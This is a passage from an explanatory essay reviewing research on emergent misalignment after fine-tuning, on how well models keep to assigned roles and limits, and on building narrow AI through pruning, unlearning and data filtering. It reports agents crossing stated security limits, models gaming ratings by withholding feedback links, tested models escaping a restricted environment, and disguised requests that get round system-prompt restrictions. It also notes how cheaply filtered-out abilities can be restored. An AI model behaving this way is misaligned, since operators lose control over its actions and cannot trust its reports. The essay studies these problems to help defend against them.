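| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

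Lost ability may explain part of Ministral's score, but it cannot explain the whole effect, because four models became clearly more misaligned while their ability scores fell by at most 1.7 points. For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, and those versions showed almost no increase in misalignment. This is the best evidence so far that the content of the answers causes the effect, and it is reassuring for companies whose training data is sound.

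Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, but it may not be inherently safer. The researchers used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, LoRA left a large part of the network untouched, so another method might affect it more.

The benchmark showed no clear relationship between susceptibility and model size, but its largest model has 70 billion weights. This result doesn't necessarily contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, who found consistent effects from insecure code only in models with more than 200 billion.

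The misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions closely tracked how much a model had changed overall, but was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Across the 104 combinations of model and data, the rate had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average Δ. Yet among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Training on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the eight questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18. A company could therefore run this standard test, find no misalignment and release a model that had become more prejudiced.

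EMERGE still relies on language models as judges, though it averages the scores of two. It also includes only one training run per combination, which is a serious limitation given how much Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs sometimes differed.

### Prevention and repair

Stopping training early is the simplest remedy. In five of the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier version of the model that had learned at least 90% of the task and was not significantly misaligned. They found no such version for any model trained on bad medical advice. Some early versions may also have been less safe than they looked, since hostile prompts brought out about as much misalignment in the early version of Qwen3-235B as in the fully trained one.

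OpenAI's customers cannot stop GPT-4o's fine-tuning partway, but they can lower the learning rate. Lowering it to 3% of the default reduced misalignment by 76.5% while preserving 97.7% of the model's task performance.

A small amount of further training can repair this misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The model that received health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, so training on a different subject may hide the broad misalignment without removing the tendency to write insecure code.

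Another method, inoculation prompting, works much like the security course. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that accounts for the bad behaviour, so the model is less likely to adopt a bad character. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but suitable prompts could bring much of the misalignment back. They also describe concept ablation, which removes unwanted concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning. It reduced misalignment about tenfold in two models, but researchers must interpret each model's features by hand.

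Nadaf tried three ways of removing the persona from a trained model's weights, and all of them failed. One edited model became misaligned again at the same dose of the persona as an unedited one. In another study that Nadaf cites, steering a model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

Operators can also correct the activations each time the model runs. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) adjusted only the tokens whose activations fell on the dishonest side of a threshold. This restored honesty in an emergently misaligned model and generally did less damage to its abilities than steering every token. The fine-tuned weights don't change, so the protection lasts only while the operator keeps the correction on.

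A company that fine-tunes a general model should first check its training data, then compare how the model handles subjects outside its task before and after training. Instructing the fine-tuned model to stay on its subject is a separate safeguard, and it does not undo the changes made by fine-tuning.

### Networks that were never general

All of these experiments began with general language models, so they provide little evidence about a chess engine or a protein predictor trained from scratch. The persona account gives a reason to expect a different result, because a protein predictor has not learned to imitate villains, and fine-tuning it on incorrect structures should not bring out such a character. It would probably predict structures less accurately, and perhaps do worse on related tasks such as predicting how proteins bind, but it cannot give financial advice.

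Even for language models, the origin of the character is uncertain. Nadaf extracted the persona subspace from a model already trained to follow instructions, so the subspace could come from pre-training, instruction training or both.

The language models that Hassid and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics alone would make a useful test, because they learned English from worked solutions instead of from the whole range of human writing. If one of them became deceptive in other ways after fine-tuning on subtly wrong proofs, the persona account would need revision, and so would the assumption that training a model only on narrow data protects it from this kind of change.

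## Whether a general model keeps to a single assigned job

To avoid the side effects of fine-tuning, such as emergent misalignment, a company can leave a general model's weights unchanged and describe the job in the system prompt. The company's software places this text before the user's messages.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote 21 such prompts for *OffTopicEval*. One creates BankHelper, which explains to bank customers how to check a balance or activate a card. The prompt lists what BankHelper may do and must refuse, such as giving investment advice or discussing politics. It also tells the model to resist attempts to change its rules, supplies an apology to use for requests outside the job, and gives several sample replies.

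None of this removes an ability. A language model calculates

P(reply | instructions, message; θ)

which is the probability of each possible reply, given the operator's instructions, the user's message and the model's weights θ. A new system prompt changes the instructions but leaves θ as it was, so a model that could explain the French Revolution before it became BankHelper still can. Training has taught the model to give the operator's instructions a lot of weight. But the instructions and the message both enter the calculation as text, and nothing in the formula makes the instructions binding.

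Users sometimes find that a chatbot assigned one job can still do others. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that in March 2026 people discovered that the ordering assistant of the restaurant chain Chipotle would also answer programming questions and write code. McLaughlin and Holmes report in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that Sierra, a startup whose software runs other companies' chatbots, apologised to the clothing retailer Gap after somebody got Gap's chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany.

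Off-topic answers can have more serious consequences in regulated software. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that should only answer questions about setting up and using a clinical research platform. Recommending a treatment may breach regulations or professional norms even if the recommendation is correct.

### Plain and disguised requests

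Lei and colleagues tested how well models keep to an assigned job by giving all 21 roles to 20 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They sent each model messages that belonged to its job and plain out-of-domain queries, which were exam questions on subjects such as astronomy and law. They also sent the same exam questions rewritten by another language model to look like part of the job.

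The disguise defeated most of the models. Three of the larger ones, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B, failed to refuse 12.24% of the plain queries on average and 82.96% of the disguised ones. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 70.72%, but its detailed results show that this is the size of the increase in percentage points.)

A model could get a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything, so the overall score also depends on how often the model accepts messages that belong to its job. The score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate *A* and the average refusal rate *R*:

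score = 2*AR* / (*A* + *R*)

Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of the messages that belonged to its job. It refused 99.32% of plain out-of-domain queries and 28.70% of disguised ones, an average of 64.01%. Its score is therefore

2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77%

A model that refused every message would score zero. But a company that saw only Qwen's score of almost 78% might not realise that the model answered more than seven in ten disguised queries. The table gives English results for some of the open models and for several that companies offer only as a service.

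| Model | Accepts messages within the job | Refuses plain queries | Refuses disguised queries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09% |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04% |
| Mistral 24B (open) | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96% |
| Qwen-3 235B (open) | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77% |
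| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05% |
| Llama-3.3 70B (open) | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93% |

Companies have since replaced the leading models in this table, so the individual scores are out of date. The top two still show that a written job description can keep a model in its role far more reliably than it did for the open models. Even so, Lei and colleagues got a Claude Opus model and ChatGPT-5 to answer programming questions outside their roles by disguising the requests further.

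Letting a model reason at length before answering raised Qwen-3 30B's score from 65.10% to 88.64% but lowered Qwen-3 32B's from 71.61% to 34.17%.

Once a model has answered one out-of-domain query, it can become more likely to answer others. Using a role called HRHelper, the researchers first got each model to answer a disguised query and then sent it another message. Llama-3.3 70B then refused 52.99% of plain out-of-domain queries, compared with 99.60% at the start of a conversation. Mistral 24B still refused nearly all the plain queries, but its refusals of disguised ones fell from 92.92% to 29.17%. This is probably because the model calculates its next reply from text that now includes the earlier answer, which works like an example of how to respond.

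Answering an astronomy question is harmless in itself, but Lei and colleagues treat it as a sign that the operator has lost control of the assistant, which might then break more important rules. That inference seems uncertain because, as they point out, developers have concentrated on training models to refuse harmful requests. A model could answer astronomy questions as BankHelper and still refuse to help with fraud. The results are better evidence about whether models stay on their assigned subject, which most of these models did not do reliably.

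### Reminding the model of its job

Lei and colleagues suspected that a user's request weakens the effect of the system prompt because it comes immediately before the reply. They therefore added a reminder after each request, telling the model to focus on its system prompt again. Llama-3.3 70B improved the most, gaining 41 points overall. It refused 85.43% of disguised queries, up from 4.21%, and still accepted 98.29% of the messages that belonged to its job. Qwen-3 30B gained 27 points.

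The reminder made some other models too cautious. Gemma-3 27B accepted 37.14% of the messages within its job, down from 73.71%, so its score fell by 13 points. Mistral 24B's score rose by 8 points in English, but in Chinese its acceptance rate dropped from 75.43% to 30.48%. An operator would therefore need to test a reminder on each model and in each language that customers use.

A different reminder had the model restate the request in its shortest form, which tends to remove any disguise. This raised GPT-5's score from 89.04% to 92.17% and Llama's by 23 points. Both reminders also made the model state whether it would answer before it responded, which may account for some of the improvement.

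Longer instructions helped up to a point. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18.38% of plain queries when the system prompt contained only the first of its eight paragraphs, 84.64% with six paragraphs, and 70.69% with all eight. It never refused more than 5% of the disguised queries.

Fine-tuning models to tell the two kinds of message apart was less successful. The researchers trained two models on 2,000 examples from ten roles. Gemma-3 27B's score fell from 63.78% to 58.20%. A small Qwen model's score fell from 50.92% to 8.89% because it began to accept almost everything. This was a single small experiment, so other kinds of training may work better.

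### When the limit blocks the goal

BankHelper can do its whole job without discussing astronomy. An agent is in a harder position when a forbidden action would let it finish its task. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 30 computer-security tasks that an agent can finish only by crossing a stated limit. Eight models attempted each task three times without the limit and three times with each of two wordings of it, for a total of 2,160 runs, 1,440 of them with a limit.

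The runs without a limit measure the agents' ability. In the runs with a limit, agents could finish the task only by crossing it, which happened 227 times. Agents that didn't finish may also have crossed the limit, so Caldwell and colleagues had another language model read the records of those runs. It found 331 more violations. In 46 of these, the agent had obtained the answer through a forbidden action but had not submitted it, so a check of only the submitted work would have missed the violation.

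Agents crossed the limit in 558 of the 1,440 runs, about 39%. Adherence, the share of runs without a violation, ranged from 34.4% to 86.7% across the eight models. True adherence is probably somewhat higher, because the judging model was too strict. An expert checked 50 of the runs it had flagged and found no violation in 14 of them. The expert also checked 50 runs it had cleared and found no missed violations.

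Caldwell and colleagues describe their violation rates as an upper bound because the agent in their tasks must either give up or break the rule, whereas in ordinary work it can often reach the same goal properly. But this reasoning covers only pressure from the task, and nobody in these tests tried to trick the agent into breaking the rule, as a hostile user might. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested, which could have made them more or less careful.

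A model's ability does not reliably predict whether it keeps to a limit. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 81.1% of the tasks when it had no limit and kept to the limit in 70.0% of the restricted runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 71.1% of the unrestricted tasks but kept to the limit in only 34.4% of the restricted runs. The two weakest models each finished 12.2% of the unrestricted tasks and had the highest adherence, perhaps partly because they were not able enough to reach the limit. A company choosing a model therefore needs to know both its completion rate and its adherence rate.

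Wording the instructions more formally is unlikely to solve the problem. Overall violation rates were within half a percentage point of each other for a casual message and a formal list of rules, although the difference for one model was 11 points.

Leading models also differed widely in *AcademiClaw* (2026), which tested whether agents stayed inside a designated workspace while they carried out complex tasks. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 84.6, GPT-5.4 71.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 31.6. The paper suggests that Gemini may have searched more widely after its first attempts failed. Safety scores correlated little with task performance, so safer agents did not seem less useful.

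Operators may also want to limit an assistant's methods. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models, mostly from 2025, in eight situations where an unintended method would earn a high score. In one, a customer-service assistant has to send every customer a link for rating its work, but could improve its ratings by not sending the link to angry customers. Instructions that explicitly forbade the exact trick reduced the average rate of specification gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The instructions almost stopped models from recording invalid sales to meet a quota, but made less difference in programming tasks. Instructions would probably be less effective in practice, because operators can't forbid a trick they haven't thought of.

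### Asking a general model to win at chess

Unlike a chess engine, a general model has to be told to play chess, and it plays worse. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates ratings of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster.

Software can limit a general model to the same narrow range of effects as an engine. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had general models play each other through a program that accepts only legal moves. The model receives the position and the earlier moves as text and must return a single move. Any other output leaves the board unchanged, and a model that fails four times in a row loses the game. The platform's poker program replaces a second consecutive illegal action with the most cautious legal one.

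Suppose an operator gives the same model control of a computer and tells it to win a game of chess. The operator has specified a result, and the model can now act on anything it can reach through the computer, which may include the software that runs the game. The operator can also tell it to win by playing good moves, but it may not comply. Because the model knows about computers as well as chess, it could think of ways to win outside the game. In the setup that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used, it would have no way to carry them out.

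### What instructions and permissions can guarantee

The chess program limits the model by permission, because software outside the model decides which outputs take effect. BankHelper's system prompt limits the model by instruction, which works only if the model complies. A shop could protect its customers' privacy either way. It could tell its assistant to discuss only the customer's own orders, or connect the assistant to a function that returns only the orders of whoever is logged in. A cleverly written message might get the assistant to ignore the instruction, but no message can make a correctly written function return somebody else's order, because the function selects orders by login.

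Tests can measure how often a model follows an instruction, but they cannot guarantee that it always will. In tests by Lei and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.19% of disguised queries. At that rate, a user who sent 100 of them would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent, because a determined user can learn from each refusal. Still, an instruction can express limits that are very hard to program, such as a ban on financial advice.

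Permissions can guarantee limits on an assistant's actions. If the shop's refund function rejects any amount over £50, no single refund will exceed £50, whatever the assistant writes. But the function does not ensure that refunds go to the right people. Unless the shop also limits the daily total, the assistant could pay £50 to each of 1,000 fraudulent customers, or £50,000 in all.

The guarantee also depends on the software that enforces it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models it was testing with some safeguards switched off had escaped a restricted environment and entered another company's systems. Anyone operating a general model with security skills therefore has to assume that the model might look for flaws in the software that restricts it.

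Permissions are least effective at controlling what an assistant writes, because a chatbot must be allowed to reply, and an essay about Nazi Germany is a reply. A lawyer whom Gizmodo interviewed about a programming tool that ran on Chipotle's assistant said that it involved no hacking, and compared it to taking too many free samples in a shop. A company could restrict the model to a list of prepared replies, like the small set of canned responses that chatbots used before generative AI, as McLaughlin and Holmes note. This would give the company a guarantee about the text but make the assistant much less useful to customers.

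A filter can provide some protection without limiting the model to a list of allowed replies. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a gate that rejects or redirects requests outside the assigned job and is trained only on examples of requests within it. The gate sometimes accepts requests outside the job and rejects requests within it, and it may wrongly reject some groups of users or some topics more often than others. The paper therefore recommends combining it with other filters, and with human review when the stakes are high.

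Adding a filter to a model may help less than their separate error rates suggest. If each lets through 5% of out-of-domain queries, and their errors are independent, only 0.25% get past both. But a disguised query that gets past the model may well get past the filter too, in which case the figure could be close to 5%.

Caldwell and colleagues suggest using their tasks to compare such controls. Testers would keep the model the same and add a filter or a human checkpoint, or give it fewer tools. They would then measure how far violations fall and how much of the agent's permitted work the control also prevents. When a limit applies, the present tasks have no permitted solution, so testers can use them to measure only the fall in violations. Caldwell and colleagues plan to add tasks that an agent can finish either within the limit or by crossing it.

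## Whether strong systems can be built narrow

Instructions and permissions do not remove a general model's abilities. A developer who wants a system without abilities beyond its task could train one on that task alone, remove abilities from a general model, or leave certain subjects out of a general model's training. Each approach may make the system worse at its task, and abilities that seem to be gone may come back.

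Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied the first two approaches in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They note that the best models at mathematics and programming also contain knowledge of Roman history and home cooking, and they ask whether developers could get the skills without the unrelated knowledge.

### A hard task built from easier ones

Michaud and colleagues invented a task based on parity, or whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each input is a string of bits, with control bits that specify which subtasks to solve, followed by task bits. Each subtask is to find the parity of the task bits at a fixed set of positions, which the network has to learn from examples. If several control bits are on, the answer is the parity of the task bits at the positions for all of those subtasks combined.

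Suppose the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 0, subtask A uses positions 1 and 4, and subtask B uses positions 3 and 6. The answer to each subtask is 1 if the bits at its positions include an odd number of 1s, and 0 if they include an even number.

| Task | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 1 |
| A and B together | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |

The last answer is also the parity of the other two answers, 0 and 1. A network that can already solve A and B therefore only has to combine their results.

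The real experiment had 64 task bits and four simple subtasks. Each subtask involved four positions, so the hard task that combined them involved 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the five tasks, and 27 of them learned the hard one within two billion examples, typically within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the hard task alone learned it within two billion examples, even though all of their examples were of that task, rather than one in five.

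One reason is the size of the search. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 positions from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Another is that a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still gets half of all random strings wrong, so training has almost nothing to build on. With the simple subtasks in the mixture, the network can find four positions at a time and then compute the parity of the four answers.

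Networks with two hidden layers did better than networks with one. Of the 40 single-layer networks, 19 succeeded, and those took much longer. This fits the explanation, since one layer can solve the subtasks and the next can combine the answers. But even the single-layer networks learned faster from the mixture than from the hard task alone, so combining earlier answers in a later layer can't fully explain the benefit.

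Michaud and colleagues caution that the task is "fairly contrived" and that real tasks may not show such strong effects. They point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text. The mixture was also broad only in that it included parts of the hard task. The experiment supports teaching a narrow system the easier parts of its own job, but it gives no reason to think that a programming system has to learn about cooking. However, developers may not know what the easier parts are, and for a job such as advising a company they could include a great deal of general knowledge.

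### Cutting a general model down

If only broad training produces a skill, developers might train a general model and then extract the skill. One method is pruning, which deletes parts of a network. To decide which parts to delete, Michaud and colleagues scored each one by

*s* = |average loss with the part − average loss without it|

where the loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, measured only on the narrow task. They then deleted the parts with the lowest scores. For large networks, they estimated the scores instead of testing every deletion.

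A second method, distillation, trains a usually smaller network to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one. A third adds a sparsity penalty during further training on the narrow task. Each neuron adds an amount proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so a neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds an amount proportional to √(9 + 16) = 5. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking all the weights of an unneeded neuron to nearly zero, which makes the neuron safe to delete.

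In some parity networks that had learned two separate hard tasks, pruning to keep one task often left part of the other, which a little retraining could bring back. How much came back depended on the network's random starting weights. In the network that the researchers trained with the sparsity penalty before pruning, they could not recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

In the next test, Michaud and colleagues started with a network that had two layers of 1,200 hidden neurons and classified handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy. They wanted small networks that could classify just the even digits with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning, with or without the penalty, needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch to produce a network of a given size. Only heavy pruning consistently reached the target with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. The best approach was often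 to cut the network to its final size quickly, which damaged it, and then retrain it.

In a more realistic case, they pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, to predict Python code. Its loss rose quickly as they deleted neurons, but a little further training on Python repaired the damage. For a given model size and amount of data, this seemed to work much better than training a Python model from scratch or distilling one from a larger model. The result is tentative because they did not tune the training settings for each model. The comparison also doesn't count the training of the original general model.

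Deleting neurons at random worked about as well, after retraining, as deleting the lowest-scoring ones, probably because networks spread each piece of information over many neurons. Suppose one neuron computes *p* + *c* and another computes *p* − *c*, where *p* is useful for Python and *c* for cooking. The next layer can recover *p* by adding the two and *c* by subtracting them. Each neuron carries some information about both subjects, so scoring neurons individually can't separate Python from cooking, and deleting either neuron still leaves some information about both.

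A pruned Python model may therefore be smaller without being much narrower. Michaud and colleagues did not test what their digit and Python networks could do outside the narrow task, which they list as a limitation. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025) reports both general and specialised test scores for a different pruning method. When that method was applied to Llama3-8B, the average score fell from 64.1 to 47.5 on general tests and from 38.4 to 29.8 on specialised tests, so the pruned model kept about three quarters of each score.

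### Models with separable parts

Some language models have larger parts that may be easier to separate than neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, recorded which experts GPT-OSS-20B relied on while translating and deleted the others. The model's translation score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.942 to 0.930 after it lost half its experts. After it lost three quarters of them and was briefly retrained, it scored 0.902.

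Martin and colleagues found that choosing experts by their use in translation worked much better than choosing them at random. This doesn't contradict the Python result, because they made the comparison before any retraining and deleted whole experts instead of neurons. The pruned model also kept its translation ability in Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, even though the researchers had selected the experts using other languages. The remaining experts therefore seem to support translation in general. But Martin and colleagues tested only translation, so the pruned model may still be able to do many other things.

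Developers can also train a model to be easy to divide. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model in which all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts, reasoning that a document usually has one subject. Groups of experts came to specialise in subjects such as mathematics, whereas experts in an ordinary model specialise in features such as prepositions and punctuation. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered scores in that subject by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 in an ordinary model.

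### Why unlearned abilities return

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove a particular ability from a finished model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why it often fails. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because its weights had kept traces of Korean that did not show in its outputs.

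A new network with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Distillation may therefore be better than pruning for making a system narrow, because a distilled network can start with no abilities, while a pruned one keeps some of its old weights. Pruning was more efficient in the Python experiment, however.

Distilling into a completely new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one:

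new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random numbers

A larger α erases more of the old network, and β sets the size of the random numbers. The researchers then trained the damaged network to copy the undamaged one. At its strongest, this method was as durable as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computation. The tests covered small models and simple splits between skills, such as addition and subtraction versus multiplication and division, as well as a more realistic benchmark of dangerous knowledge.

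### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Data filtering removes text about a subject before a model trains on it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights after removing documents that contained terms related to biological threats. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The resulting models did much worse on questions about these threats, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

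The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own use is therefore less likely to restore an ability by accident. But the filtered models could still answer questions about threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so filtering protects less if the system can search the internet.

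Removing documents about an unwanted subject can miss a few sentences in other documents that also teach it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens about medicine. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about a 30th. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology, which overlaps with medicine. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

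Filtering training data can also make a specialised system narrower. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, and left viral proteins out of the training data for some of them. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, they became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses, the loss was mostly limited to those families. This is good evidence that some abilities depend on closely related training data, even within one field.

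However, the missing ability was cheap to restore. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences almost entirely closed the gap within 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the original training. For the largest model, this would cost under $80 in computing. Even fine-tuning on measurements from non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, closed 63% of the original gap in predicting viral mutations. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that a fine-tuning attack as long as those O'Brien and colleagues tested would cost about $50. An attacker would still need suitable data and some skill, but most protein data is public. Filtering alone is therefore weak protection for a model whose weights anyone can download.

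### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filtering fails when developers don't recognise the text they want to remove. Gradient routing lets the model learn from that text but tries to store the resulting knowledge in weights that developers can delete later. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, set aside a small group of removable weights and used three rules:

- Text that developers have labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject changes only the removable weights.
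- During training on text labelled as safe, the removable weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Text without a label can change all the weights.

Unlabelled text on the unwanted subject still tends to change the removable weights most, because they already contain related knowledge. In one test, the unwanted subject was Spanish, and a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the researchers deleted the removable weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

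Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore the original performance.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 350 | 92 million |

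Gradient routing kept more knowledge of related subjects than the stricter filter did, but it made training on general knowledge about 5% less efficient. The model had only 254 million weights, so these results are weak evidence about the largest models.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tested a similar method on models with up to 5 billion weights. One model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Developers can switch each module on or off, so a single training run gives 16 combinations, whereas filtering would require a separate run for each.

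A model retains some ability in a subject after the module for that subject is switched off. Roland and colleagues expressed this ability as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to match it. When half the training data had no labels, the share was 60% for their method and 85% for filtering. These figures are high partly because general language skill helps a model predict text on any subject. The researchers also warn that no method may be able to separate subjects that overlap heavily, and that later training in following instructions might weaken the separation.

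*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. When developers detect unintended behaviour in a training example, they train only a removable set of added weights on it and double the size of the update. This could help against specification gaming if developers can detect enough of it.

Removing virology from a general model's training does not make the model narrow. To satisfy the knowledge premise, developers would have to remove information about people, computers and the model's own situation. Human writing is full of information about people, so removing it would probably damage most of the model's useful abilities too.

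### Proteins, weather and games

Developers have avoided that problem for some tasks by never training on general text. AlphaFold learned from protein data, and the Go program KataGo learned from games against itself. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which can forecast the weather ten days ahead, learned from decades of weather records. Chess and Go engines play far above human level, while the general models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested in 2026 played chess below grandmaster level. Michaud and colleagues therefore go too far when they open their paper by saying that the most competent AI systems in any particular domain are general ones.

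In each of these tasks, the input (a board position, a protein sequence or a map of temperatures and pressures) contains most of the information the system needs, and none of it concerns people's intentions. Developers have plenty of examples, or can generate them by having a program play itself. They can check the answers against the result of a game, a laboratory measurement or the next day's weather.

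A narrow system's training data probably also includes the easier parts of its task. Chess games are full of simple captures, and many proteins contain the same short coils and folds. A chess engine can therefore learn simple skills before harder ones without any data from outside chess, unlike the parity networks, which trained only on the hard task. A strong narrow system can still be weak at something if its data contains too few examples of it, as KataGo was with rings of stones.

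Language tasks are harder to isolate. Hassid and colleagues trained a model on mathematics alone, and it did well on school problems, but not as well as the one that had general pre-training first. In Martin and colleagues' tests, the dedicated translation model NLLB-200 scored 0.918, compared with 0.942 for the unpruned general model and 0.945 for TranslateGemma, a general model adapted to translation. NLLB-200 dates from 2022, so its age may account for some of the gap. Both narrow systems were good at their tasks, but general training seems to give an advantage.

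How far developers can close that gap may depend on how general models work. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a general model's intelligence might consist of many separate skills, in which case developers should be able to extract the ones a task needs. If it comes from a single general method instead, a narrow system may be unable to match a general one at some tasks. The pruned translation model is some evidence for separate skills, but tests on other tasks might show that it is just a smaller general model.

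## Whether competition and law keep tools narrow

A developer who builds a strong narrow system can't control what others do with it. Customers connect it to other software, and competitors release versions that act without human approval. Others may find harmful uses for it, as when researchers got a drug-discovery model to propose poisons.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic and a technical reason to expect that agents will replace tools. The economic one relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person's review takes up a share *h* of the time a job needs, and the AI's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

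1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If a human accounts for a fraction *h* of the delay in a process, improving the software can never speed up the whole process by more than a factor of 1/*h*. Gwern gives the example of a share-trading program in which a human overseer causes half the delay. The firm can never trade more than twice as fast, however good the program becomes.

Suppose a program takes 54 minutes to write a report and an analyst takes 6 minutes to check it. Removing the analyst would save a tenth of the time. If the program becomes 100 times faster, the whole job takes 6.54 minutes, and removing the analyst would make it about 12 times as fast. The analyst is as useful as before, but the company now loses far more output by keeping the check.

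Reviewers can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of an engine. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among several moves the engine suggested. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare the openings.

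A firm that removes its reviewers may be unable to step in when something goes wrong. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses mounted before its staff could work out what its software was doing. In some fields, that risk is a good reason to keep paying for reviews. A £5 check that prevents one error per 1,000 cases is worth the money if an error costs more than £5,000, which is plausible for a medical scan but not for a song recommendation. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to continue.

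Chess engines and trading programs stay narrow even when people let them act on their own. Gwern's economic argument is therefore a much stronger objection to the action premise, the claim that a system has no way to affect its operators, than to the knowledge premise. YouTube, another of Gwern's examples, went from predicting the next video a user would watch to choosing videos by reinforcement learning. This made its recommender more like an agent, but it still learned only to recommend videos.

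### Choosing what to compute and what to learn from

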